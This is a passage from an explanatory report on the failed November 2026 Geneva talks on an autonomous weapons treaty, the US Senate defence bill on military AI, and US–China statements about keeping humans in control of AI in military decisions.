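Governments discussed these questions in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

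The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few states could block the proposal. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also describes an outcome without a firm commitment.

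Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny attribute the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. These accounts are compatible if both governments opposed a binding treaty and Russia held out in the final session. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny reported that both were trying to block binding rules.

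A negotiating mandate would not have changed the rules for CCAs soon, since a treaty takes time to negotiate and binds only the states that join it. The existing law of war still applies to every attack. In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill, though committee approval did not make it law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

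The United States and China also discussed military AI in November, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In China's broader account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Without a text, it is impossible to tell whether approving a target before the link fails would count as human involvement.
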